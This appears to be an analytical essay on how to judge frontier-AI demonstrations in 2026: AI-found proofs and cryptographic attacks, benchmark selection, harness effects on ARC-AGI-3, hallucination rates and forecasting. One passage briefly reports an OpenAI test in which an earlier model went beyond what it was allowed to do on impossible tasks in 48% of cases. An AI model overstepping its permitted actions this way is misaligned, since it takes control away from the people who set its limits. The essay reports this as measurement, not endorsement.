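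OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that an initially smooth fluid flow can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it. A vortex forms, shrinks and stretches, and spins ever faster, although its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean.

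Anyone with a computer and the Lean files can check this proof without trusting OpenAI or understanding the vortex. Specialists need to confirm that the formal statement matches the prize problem. They can compare it with the four acceptable statements that the Clay Institute set out long before the AI existed. OpenAI's proof establishes the two in which the equations can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

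That is enough to establish the existence claim: an AI system has solved a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades.

### The HAWK attack and the elliptic-curve seeds

Some cryptographic results can instead be checked by running them. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody was using it to protect real data. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. One researcher worked with the model, which needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

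The attack came with a demonstration program that runs from start to finish. A sceptic can create a secret key, run the program and see whether it recovers the key, which a wrong method would almost never do by luck. The test works directly only for small keys. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, so the claim about them depends on the mathematics. HAWK's designers were the people best placed to find a flaw, and Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, before publishing it. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) accepts the finding, even though Leiden researchers had helped to design HAWK.

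Widely used American standards for elliptic-curve cryptography, adopted in 2000, rely on starting numbers, or seeds, that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without explaining their origin. Some people suspected that the agency had picked them to create a secret weakness. The best-known innocent explanation was an anecdote that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joking sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, and then forgotten the wording.

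In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* found that the ECDSA curve seeds came from an ordinary random number generator initialized from the computer's clock.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how to check this. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote a separate program that followed the same steps. Given the right dates and times from 1997 and 1998, it produced the published seeds.

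The match cannot be a coincidence, no matter how many wrong theories Claude tried first. Each seed is 160 binary digits long, so there are about 10^48 possible seeds. Even if someone tried each of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as a starting time and took 10,000 candidates from each, the chance of hitting a particular seed by luck would be less than one in 10^36.

The explanation is not quite complete, because the recipe yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published and Valsorda could not find out why the agency skipped the others. But choosing clock times and skipping a few candidates would have given the NSA far too little freedom to plant the kind of weakness critics had proposed.

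### How many attempts failed

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) states the general claim about AI and research in deliberately unspecific terms: some tools will be able to do some research tasks, at some cost, with some human supervision, at some success rate and to some standard of correctness. A checked proof establishes the standard of correctness for one task, but not the cost, the amount of supervision or the success rate.

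OpenAI had its agents work on every open Millennium problem and a few other important problems, and in September announced a solution to only one Millennium problem, Navier–Stokes. The other five should not count as failures, because they never got a full attempt. OpenAI moved agents from them to Navier–Stokes when the agents solved a related question about frictionless fluids.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost of each result at less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

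On 6 October OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised statistics on this number, along with hundreds of new results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that about 4,000 problems led to 722 papers in 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

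Dividing 372 by 4,000 puts the model's success rate at roughly 9%. The 372 are groups of papers, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) explains that they include substantial progress as well as full solutions. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version may contain errors. The rate also applies only to the problems OpenAI chose. Still, a mathematician can reasonably expect from this figure that the model will probably fail on any one open problem but succeed on a good number if it tries hundreds.

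Epoch AI publishes the attempts in its own tests from the start. *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that Epoch AI runs each model four times on each open problem, with a limit of one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. It adds a solution to its headline chart only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

### Cost and human help

The cost of a result has varied widely. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which would put the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. The internal model's real cost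 could be quite different.

By contrast, the average result in the October release used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average excludes failed problems. If each of those used as much, the total would be about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups. A university department could still afford that, but very few could have paid for the September effort.

Human help is harder to express as a single number. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof. They later used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The agents came up with those ideas, but people decided where to direct the effort. The HAWK researcher mostly advised on organising the work and was not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

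In another Anthropic project, a researcher asked Claude to improve on the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Claude ended its first runs by reporting that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told it that models tend not to try because they believe the problem is impossible, and later that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Claude found an improved attack a few days later. The researcher's messages contained no cryptography and contributed mainly persistence, but someone who accepted Claude's first answer would have concluded that the model couldn't do it.

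Such cases are hard to classify. Epoch AI used to record a problem as solved by AI only if the system had worked alone, and otherwise credited people. *Open Problems* explains that in September 2026 Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for solutions that people directed but would probably not have reached without the AI. The seeds could fit that label too. Anthropic credits Claude in its headline, while Valsorda credits ten named people at the company.

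### Who deserves the credit

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't show where the idea came from. The idea's origin became the subject of a serious dispute over Navier–Stokes.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the subject for about a year with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They built on a method by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and used Anthropic's models to explore it. According to Scientific American, on 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down, and they checked the proof in Lean. They had not published the proof when OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof circulated among mathematicians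 before the announcement, and that OpenAI has denied all the allegations.

OpenAI acknowledges that it started after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, which prompted the work. They realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It says that the proofs differ significantly, and that the Euler results also differ because the pair's version includes an outside force and its own does not. OpenAI also says it offered to announce the results together, and it acknowledges that the pair solved the version with a force first.

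OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it cannot rule this out.

The order of events and the difference between the proofs do not settle whether the pair's work helped OpenAI. A rumour that a problem has been solved helps a laboratory decide where to direct its computing power, even if nobody passes on any of the proof. Outsiders could determine more with access to OpenAI's training data and the agents' records. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used. Axios described the wider worry as whether researchers can safely use the big laboratories' tools for unpublished work.

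Mathematicians also object that outsiders cannot study the systems behind the proofs. An advisory group that OpenAI had helped set up asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but rejected that request, arguing that it needs to evaluate its models on mathematics to build better research tools. In the October release, it published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

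### Results that nobody can run

The attack on weakened AES was much harder to check than the one on HAWK. It would need far more data than anyone could collect, so nobody can test it by recovering a key. Claude found it in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by an outside cryptographer, calls the AES and HAWK results "very different in quality", although the company announced them together and each had cost about $100,000.

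Lean does not always remove this bottleneck. Someone has to translate each proof into Lean, and as of October OpenAI had done so for many of its results but not all. Cryptographers also make claims about how long an attack would take, which may depend on assumptions that a proof checker cannot test. Anthropic reported that its researchers were reaching the limits of their knowledge and had spent the vast majority of the previous few months verifying what Claude had found.

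## Judging a frontier-model demonstration at the end of 2026

Checking one proof can settle a mathematical question, but most demonstrations of frontier models (the most capable general models at a given date) settle much less, because the company wants customers to believe that the model will also do well on their own tasks. How well a demonstration supports that belief depends on how the company chose the tasks, how many attempts the model made, what help and computing power it had, what the company compared it with, who checked the results, and whether customers can buy the same system.

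### Chosen tasks and repeated attempts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it the world's most intelligent model and reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. The announcement also showed the model filling in a tax form and looking for low-carb snacks.

Outside testers had more mixed results. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gave the model 61 points on a broad index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported a record score in mathematics but ranked the model behind Fable 5.1 at writing software. According to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no result on GDPval,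 a test of professional work. These findings don't contradict OpenAI's figures, but a company choosing a model to write software needed figures other than the ones OpenAI gave.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the choice of test. Willison notes that one of Astra's scores, 99.2% on a test of working out what a compiled program does, counts a task as solved if the model succeeds within four attempts. Anyone who will act on the first answer needs the single-attempt rate, which would be about 70% if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent. Without those assumptions, it could be as high as 99.2%, or as low as about 25% if the model typically succeeded only once in four tries.

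### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, then complete each level in as few moves as possible. The score compares the player's number of moves with a human baseline.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains the two ways it tests models. In the standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and has to write notes for itself to remember its plans. The other setup uses memory features designed by the model's maker. The model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and software condenses the history when it grows too long.

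GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, scored 100% on the setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The adapted score is closer to what OpenAI's customers will get, because OpenAI's own products use the same memory features as the adapted setup. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and using it can change their ranking. According to Mowshowitz's review of Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 79% on the standard setup, which puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra there.

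Scores from the two setups should not be compared with each other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the adapted one in September. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare the era of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra was AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

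The amount of computing matters too. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, or at least about $140 a game, since it covered only some of the benchmark's 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted.

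### The comparator and the checker

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means only that every game is within some people's ability. Some commentators treat 100% as the human score, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scores 40% is therefore far below 100% but close to the average tester.

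The baseline for counting moves also reflects only typical successful players. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that it plays more efficiently than typical successful players, but the test did not compare it with the best ones.

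Sometimes the natural comparison for an AI system is another tool. In a test for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Whether that is worrying depends on how well people do with an ordinary search engine. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that search had never been neutral or perfectly useful either.

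A company may also be the only one to have checked its own result. OpenAI wrote a test of whether a model would go beyond what it was allowed to do when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The drop is too large to ignore, but OpenAI chose the cases, and how much a rate of 0% rules out depends on how many it used. An outside test was less favorable to GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz, gave it 37.6% for alignment, which included asking permission before acting and protecting personal data. That score was low, though it was four times the previous best.

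When a company gives selected reviewers early access to a model, it chooses who can check it first, so the early reviews can be a biased sample even if every reviewer is honest. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but complained that enthusiasts had got an advance look while sceptics had not.

### The product that customers get

In October 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of all the answers were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to build Claude into their own software.

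Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since a voter who visits Claude's website gets a different product, with different instructions and possibly different tools. Repeating the questions on the website would settle it, and the nonprofit says it did this and got comparable results. The developer interface is also a product, and voters may use it through other companies' apps.

In January 2024, researchers and election officials tested five models on similar questions and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that they had used developer interfaces, whose answers do not always match those on the web. Even two people using the same website may get different answers, as Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

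A company can also demonstrate a system that nobody can buy. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came from an unreleased model and thousands of agents, so it shows what OpenAI can do, but subscribers may not be able to do as much.

### Errors that a showcase leaves out

A demonstration made up of correct answers cannot show how a model responds when it lacks the answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model can lower its rate by responding that it does not know instead of guessing.

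Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 in its share of correct answers. But Astra's hallucination rate was 59% at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, meaning that it answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly instead of declining to answer. It gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, so about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model answers only 50 questions correctly but has a hallucination rate of 4%, so only two of its 52 answers, or about 4%, are wrong. The first model would look better in a showcase, but someone who cannot check the answers would be safer with the second.

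A high overall ranking can also hide such guesses. Avoiding them counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis's main index (2026), so cutting a model's rate of such guesses from 59% to 4% would add less than three points to its score.

### Failure stories

A report of a single failure, like a report of a single success, omits the number of attempts. Even if the system was tried only once, as planned, and failed, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. The failure disproves the claim that the system never fails, but very few other claims about its reliability.

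In 2024 many people shared screenshots of chatbots answering that "strawberry" contains two r's. The error arose because language models process text in tokens, which often contain several letters, so the models do not directly receive a word's spelling. The mistake was therefore weak evidence about how well the same model would summarise a contract or find a fault in a program. Later models that work step by step can write the letters out separately and count them.

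In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a speaker describes asking each new chatbot to play rock-paper-scissors and go first, then picking the move that beats it. When asked how the speaker keeps winning, the chatbot suggests something like an ability to read robot minds. Repeating the game with every new chatbot makes this better evidence than a single screenshot, and the results suggest that the models missed the obvious disadvantage of going first. But the same page includes a note that a newer image-generation technique had fixed another failure discussed in the conversation.

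Low scores on a proper test can also mislead, as those on ARC-AGI-3 did within a few months. The figures below are for either the standard setup or the official one that ARC Prize used earlier in the year.

| Model | Released or tested in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | spring | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
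| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% |

Frontier models all scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March. ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* described the spring results accurately. In July, ARC Prize still wrote that the games were easy for people but hard for AI, which was also fair. But both statements were badly wrong if read as forecasts for the end of the year. A new system can disprove the claim that "AI cannot do this" because the claim covers future systems too, whereas a true success story stays true.

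The test setup was part of the problem. OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not these games, so they looked at its attempts. The official software discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

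OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without special settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are defensible, but the original 7.8% was a weaker measure of the model's ability to learn than readers probably assumed. Even so, most of the later rise came from better models. If the same changes had tripled GPT-5.5's score, it would still have been only about 1%.

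### Forecasts that were too low

In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events), the public, AI experts and company leaders. Many of the numbers came from a forecasting panel that Todd had joined in August 2025. Todd also scored the predictions in a March 2025 article that some readers had dismissed as hype.

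| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
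| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

One of Todd's explanations also applies to ARC-AGI-3. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% was only about four doublings below GPT-5.6 Sol's, even though it looked like no ability at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was another three doublings below GPT-6 Astra's.

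Todd's conclusion is convincing for benchmarks and revenue, but less so for AI's effects on the world. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may also turn out too high.

The choice of forecasts also matters. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions" about AI, and only one of the five it had settled by August had come true. The failures included Hinton's prediction about radiologists and a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be extreme, so it is unsurprising that most failed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, likewise found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the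 pace in their own very aggressive scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The most dramatic forecasts were too fast, but typical ones were too slow, so the failure of a headline forecast does not show that progress has been slow.

### Why trials lag behind the models

Researchers running a trial usually have to settle on one version of the system to test, get ethical approval, recruit participants, wait for results and get the paper through review. Some of the waiting is unavoidable. The Swedish mammography trial published its full results about three years after enrolling its last participant, partly because cancers missed at screening can take up to two years to appear.

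AI companies replace their models much faster than that. ARC Prize dates the release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July 2026, GPT-6 to 2 September, GPT-6.1 Sol to 29 September and GPT-6.2 to 17 November. If a hospital had started a three-month trial of GPT-5.6 on its release day, the model would have been outdated before the hospital could analyse any results. The Kenyan trial published in 2026 tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

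Supporters of AI can fairly say that a trial of an older model underestimates current ones, but they cannot assume that a newer model would do better on the task in question. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on Artificial Analysis' coding index, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Some of a trial's findings, such as how clinicians respond to warnings and which symptoms patients forget to mention, still apply after the model is replaced.

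### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can preregister a test by publishing the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring rules before running it. This takes little effort and stops anyone from picking the best results afterwards. But if the tasks are public, a company can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The researchers can instead publish encrypted tasks and release the key later, much as *First Proof* did with its answers.

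Keeping test questions private guards more thoroughly against models being trained on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on tasks that are not public, and since October 60% of Artificial Analysis' index has come from tests with private questions or answers. But outsiders then cannot look for mistakes, which matters because Artificial Analysis had to revise ambiguous or wrong questions when it updated AA-Omniscience.

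A rolling trial keeps recruiting while the software changes, and researchers analyse each version separately. The results stay current but are less precise. If 4,000 patients are split equally across four versions, each version has 1,000 patients and a margin of error twice that of the full trial. Researchers can pool the versions, but the result is then an average across products, some of which are no longer sold. They can also compare each new version with the last, as METR did in its pilot, but that doesn't show how the software compares with using no AI.

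Outside evaluators can test a model within days, for relatively little money. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists the cost of running the model through the firm's index as $3,013.30. ARC Prize's standard run of the same model cost about $26,000. Most hospitals and universities could pay the smaller amount for every major release, but a clinical trial of every release would be impossible.

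Evaluators also have trouble keeping up with the models. Artificial Analysis (2026) released an interim version of its index in September because models were improving so quickly, then replaced the whole index in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the version in use at its launch and 57 on the October version. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the October version. Comparing 61 with 62 would suggest almost no progress, but the gain on the same version was five points. The firm now also publishes a separate index on a continuous scale to allow such comparisons.

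It seems best to combine cheap tests of every release, run by outside evaluators, with slow, expensive trials that focus on how people use the software and on decisions where mistakes cause serious harm. Buyers can also try the system on their own cases, as Rigshospitalet did with Watson and Answer.AI did with Devin. Twenty or thirty tasks are enough to expose a product that mostly fails, if the buyer chooses them beforehand and counts every result.

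### The launch of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's Noam Brown announced GPT-6.2 Astra by saying that for $20 a month, customers could use a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Because the claim covers only "some domains", little more than one example is needed to make it true. OpenAI's mathematical results make it credible for parts of mathematics. The 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 does little to support it, because that benchmark compares models with ordinary members of the public.

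Mowshowitz calls the graphs OpenAI put first "somewhat selected". In most of them, Anthropic's best models reached similar scores but cost much more to run. Artificial Analysis, which did its own testing, largely confirmed the cost advantage. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and first on a test of scientific research tasks. It found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on coding.

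These scores are for the maximum effort setting. A subscriber who uses a lower setting may get worse results, though how much worse depends on the task and the setup, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

Mowshowitz reports that most users' reactions were negative, largely because the model often misjudged what they wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded at the launch that the company still had work to do to make its models "nice to work with". People who post reactions are not a random sample, and METR's first trial showed that users can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But they are much better able to tell whether a model did what they asked.

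A research group that can check its results has good reason to try GPT-6.2 Astra. A programmer who already uses GPT-6 Astra has little reason to expect better code from switching, but would pay 20% less per token. Someone who wants facts but can't check them should probably choose a model that guesses less.
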